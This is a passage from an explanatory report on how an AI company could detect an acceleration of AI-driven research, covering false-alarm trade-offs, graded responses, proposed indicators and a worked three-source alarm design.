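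The way a company combines its indicators also affects how often it gets false alarms and how quickly it detects an acceleration. If it has four independent tests and responds when any of them gives an alarm, it will get a false alarm in 19% of normal quarters, or about every 16 months. Requiring two independent tests to agree reduces false alarms to one normal quarter in 400, but the company then catches only 36% of accelerations in their first quarter, compared with 60% using a single test.

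### Weak signals and lost credibility

Some experts would act on weak signals because strong ones may arrive too late. CSET's workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes a possible future in which companies secretly accelerate research enormously, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside those companies. It also warns that evidence about the hardest research tasks may appear only shortly before full automation.

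Many people inside AI companies share the concern. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks self-improving AI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports more than 1,350 signatures from AI company employees on a statement calling for an international effort to build tools for managing the speed of AI development. In September 2026, almost two months before METR published its estimate, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

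A false alarm can stop useful work, including work on safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that fast progress could push decision-makers into hasty responses, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. A company that stops alone may also achieve little. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would mainly hand the lead to another, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. Under the rule, a lone company bears the full C_false but prevents only part of the harm, so its threshold should be higher than that of several companies acting together.

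False alarms can also make managers trust the system less. Suppose managers respond to nine alarms in ten, but after a false one they respond to only seven in ten for the next two years. With a 5% chance of an acceleration each quarter, there is a 34% chance that one begins during those two years. Each false alarm therefore adds an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.34, or about 7% of the harm from a miss. If a miss is otherwise nineteen times as harmful as a false alarm, this added harm increases the probability threshold for raising the alarm from 5% to 11%. However harmful a miss is, the threshold stays above 6%, because acting on weaker evidence would make the company less likely overall to respond to a real acceleration.

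An alarm can also lose credibility if it is raised too early. For example, one raised after Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have lost credibility when Claude Opus 4.7 appeared.

The credibility argument is good, but it doesn't justify waiting for near certainty. In this example, it raises a very low threshold by a few percentage points. It applies mainly to alarms that stop work, because few people will lose trust over a false alarm that only leads someone to repeat a test.

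### Graded responses

A company doesn't have to choose a single threshold, because each response has its own costs. The table uses invented costs in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost if nothing has changed | Harm it prevents if progress has accelerated | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests and alert outside evaluators | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Have people review more of the AI's work | 10 | 40 | 20% |
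| Postpone the next large training run | 100 | 100 | 50% |

After one alarm in the earlier example, the probability of an acceleration is 39%, so the company should repeat the tests and review more of the AI's work, but not postpone the training run. Two independent alarms justify postponing it too. If the second alarm shares the first one's errors, the probability is 50% and postponing the run is a close call.

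Grading the responses gives both sides much of what they want. The company acts on weak evidence, but only in ways that do little harm if the evidence is wrong. Public health agencies do something similar when they verify a signal before ordering control measures. Grading also makes it less important whether an estimate falls just above or just below a limit, the point on which METR questioned Anthropic's August risk report.

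A company using graded responses can keep taking the easy steps and never reach the drastic ones. It should therefore write down beforehand what evidence would trigger each step and what would end it. According to The Statesman, Anthropic said any pause framework needs rules on what would trigger and lift it, and on who checks compliance. The common limits on pretraining loss that Kaplan discusses have a condition for ending them built in. A time limit also works. If a training delay ends after six weeks unless new evidence supports it, a false alarm can delay training by no more than six weeks.

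### Proposals for better indicators

Three proposals from 2026 would give evaluators more data. Chan and colleagues describe 14 metrics, from research tests to records of how staff spend their time. The CSET report groups its indicators into broad AI abilities, tests of specific research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. Anthropic has begun to publish three figures about its own research and computing power.

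The proposals overlap, and most of their metrics were designed to measure how far automation has gone, not whether progress has sped up. The ratings below are rough judgements of how well the main metrics would work as alarms.

| Indicator | Frequency | Noise | Lead time | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research tasks | Monthly | Moderate until models saturate them | Months | Moderate |
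| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Yearly | High | Short | Low |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Each model | Moderate | None | Moderate |
| Staff surveys | Quarterly | High, mostly shared | Months | High |
| Share of research that AI leads | Monthly | Depends on definitions | Months | High |
| Division of computing power | Monthly | Low | Uncertain | Low for totals, moderate for categories |
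| Headcount and hiring | Quarterly | Low | None | Low |

Tests of research tasks give the earliest warning, because AI can usually do a task before companies rely on it for that task. The CSET report arranges research tasks on a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026 its authors knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. But four rungs give only three such intervals, so a change of pace would be hard to see.

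Chan and colleagues point out that companies will probably share strong results but may not report weak ones. If a company publishes only good results, its trend will look steeper in a year with many of them. Trials that compare people with AI are harder to manipulate, but they are expensive, and results from different years are hard to compare because the human participants differ.

The computing power needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring progress itself. Both reports include a version of this metric. The CSET report gives the example of a fixed training loss, which misses gains from reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues use scores on capability tests, which makes their version better for detecting an acceleration. However, they propose a year-over-year figure, which would respond slowly for the same reason as Forethought's eighteen-month window. A company should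 calculate the figure for each new model instead.

Anthropic's headline figure, reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, is easy to understand but depends on what counts as leading. A company could change the figure by reclassifying projects in which a person picks the question and the AI does everything else. Like OpenAI's task success rate, the figure could also double without research going any faster.

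Computing power is harder to misreport. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outsider can check how many chips a company has and how much electricity they use, but checking what the chips are doing requires inside access. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would make such checks possible.

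One of the most promising indicators in the CSET report is the share of experimental computing power that goes to experiments designed mainly by AI. A company can log this share automatically every month, and it would rise when managers begin to trust the AI's judgement about what to try. The company would still have to define what counts as designed mainly by AI, and outsiders would have to check how it labelled a sample of experiments.

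Better data may not end disagreement about what it means. The CSET workshop found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence against their view. Evaluators can limit this by agreeing in advance how likely each result would be with and without an acceleration, as in the example with 60% and 5%.

### A monitoring system for one company

A company can build a workable alarm from three sources. The design below scores models in months of normal progress, so +2 means that a model is two months ahead of the old trend.

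- **Monthly task tests.** The company runs its best internal model on a private set of research tasks. Each reading has random noise of 1.5 months. The model may also suit the tasks unusually well or badly, which adds an error of 1.5 months that all three readings in a quarter share. The quarterly average is then off by about 1.7 months. Testing every day would reduce this only to about 1.5.
- **An index point per release.** The company releases one model a quarter. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Its intervals for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro imply measurement errors of about 0.9 to 1.4 points. Models also scatter around the trend, so the design assumes a total error of 2.5 points, or 2.1 months.
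- **A quarterly panel of 20 staff.** The same people answer the same questions about their uplift, before they see the latest scores. The shared error is 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, as in the earlier survey example.

At the end of each quarter, the company combines the first two sources, weighting the task tests 60% and the index 40%. If their errors are independent, the combined score has an error of 1.35 months. The index helps only moderately, but it provides a check if the private tasks become too easy or the company starts to train for them.

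The first alarm sounds when the combined score is more than 2.2 months ahead of the old trend. The company then repeats its tests and informs outside evaluators. The score passes this threshold in 5% of normal quarters, so a false alarm occurs once every five years on average.

The second alarm also requires the panel's reported uplift to exceed 1.55 times its average over a baseline year. Noise causes this in 10% of quarters. If the panel's errors are independent of those in the scores, both signals occur in 0.5% of normal quarters, or once in fifty years on average. The second alarm leads to more expensive steps, such as postponing a training run.

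Suppose the pace doubles at the start of a quarter. The three task readings come one, two and three months later, so on average they are two months ahead of the old trend. The first alarm has a 44% chance of sounding at the end of that quarter. At the end of the next quarter, the average lead is five months and the chance is 98%. The expected delay is 3 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.01), or 4.7 months.

For the second alarm, the delay also depends on how much uplift rises. In the simple model used earlier, uplift has to rise about 2.6-fold to produce a 1.3-fold overall acceleration, and ninefold to produce a doubling. The panel would signal 93% of the time for the 1.3-fold acceleration and almost always for the doubling.

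| Alarm | False-alarm interval | Delay, 1.3 times | Delay, 2 times | Delay, 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (scores) | 5 years | 8.5 months | 4.7 months | 3.3 months |
| Second (scores and panel) | 50 years | 8.9 months | 4.7 months | 3.3 months |

The panel makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds almost no delay. Checking the scores every month would not help much, because one month after the pace triples, a model is only two months ahead of the trend, which is about as large as the error in a single reading.

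These delays apply only if the company knows its old pace exactly. If it estimates the pace from eight quarters of data, the standard error is about 7%. If the estimate is too high by that much, the first alarm takes 13 months to detect an acceleration of 1.3 and 5.7 months to detect a doubling. If the estimate is too low by that much, normal progress moves steadily ahead of the estimated trend, and the first false alarm comes after 11 months on average instead of five years. The chance of an error at least this large is about one in six in each direction. Sixteen quarters of data would reduce the standard error by almost two thirds, provided the pace was constant throughout.

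The panel's errors may not be independent either. If staff are excited about a model that happens to do well on the tests, the panel might signal in half of the quarters in which the scores give a false alarm. Expensive false alarms would then come every ten years instead of every fifty. The panel could also signal constantly, which would make the second alarm no more reliable than the first. At Anthropic, reported uplift doubled between February and March 2026, so a panel with a 2025 baseline would probably have signalled for the rest of the year. To avoid this, the company would have to compare reported uplift with its recent trend, which takes more surveys and delays the signal.

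If hiring or extra computing power causes the acceleration, the panel may never signal. The first alarm would still sound, and the evaluators would have to find the cause. The public would learn of the result later. Anthropic's risk reports cover events only until a month before publication, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. With the same lag, the public would hear about a doubling almost six months after it began.
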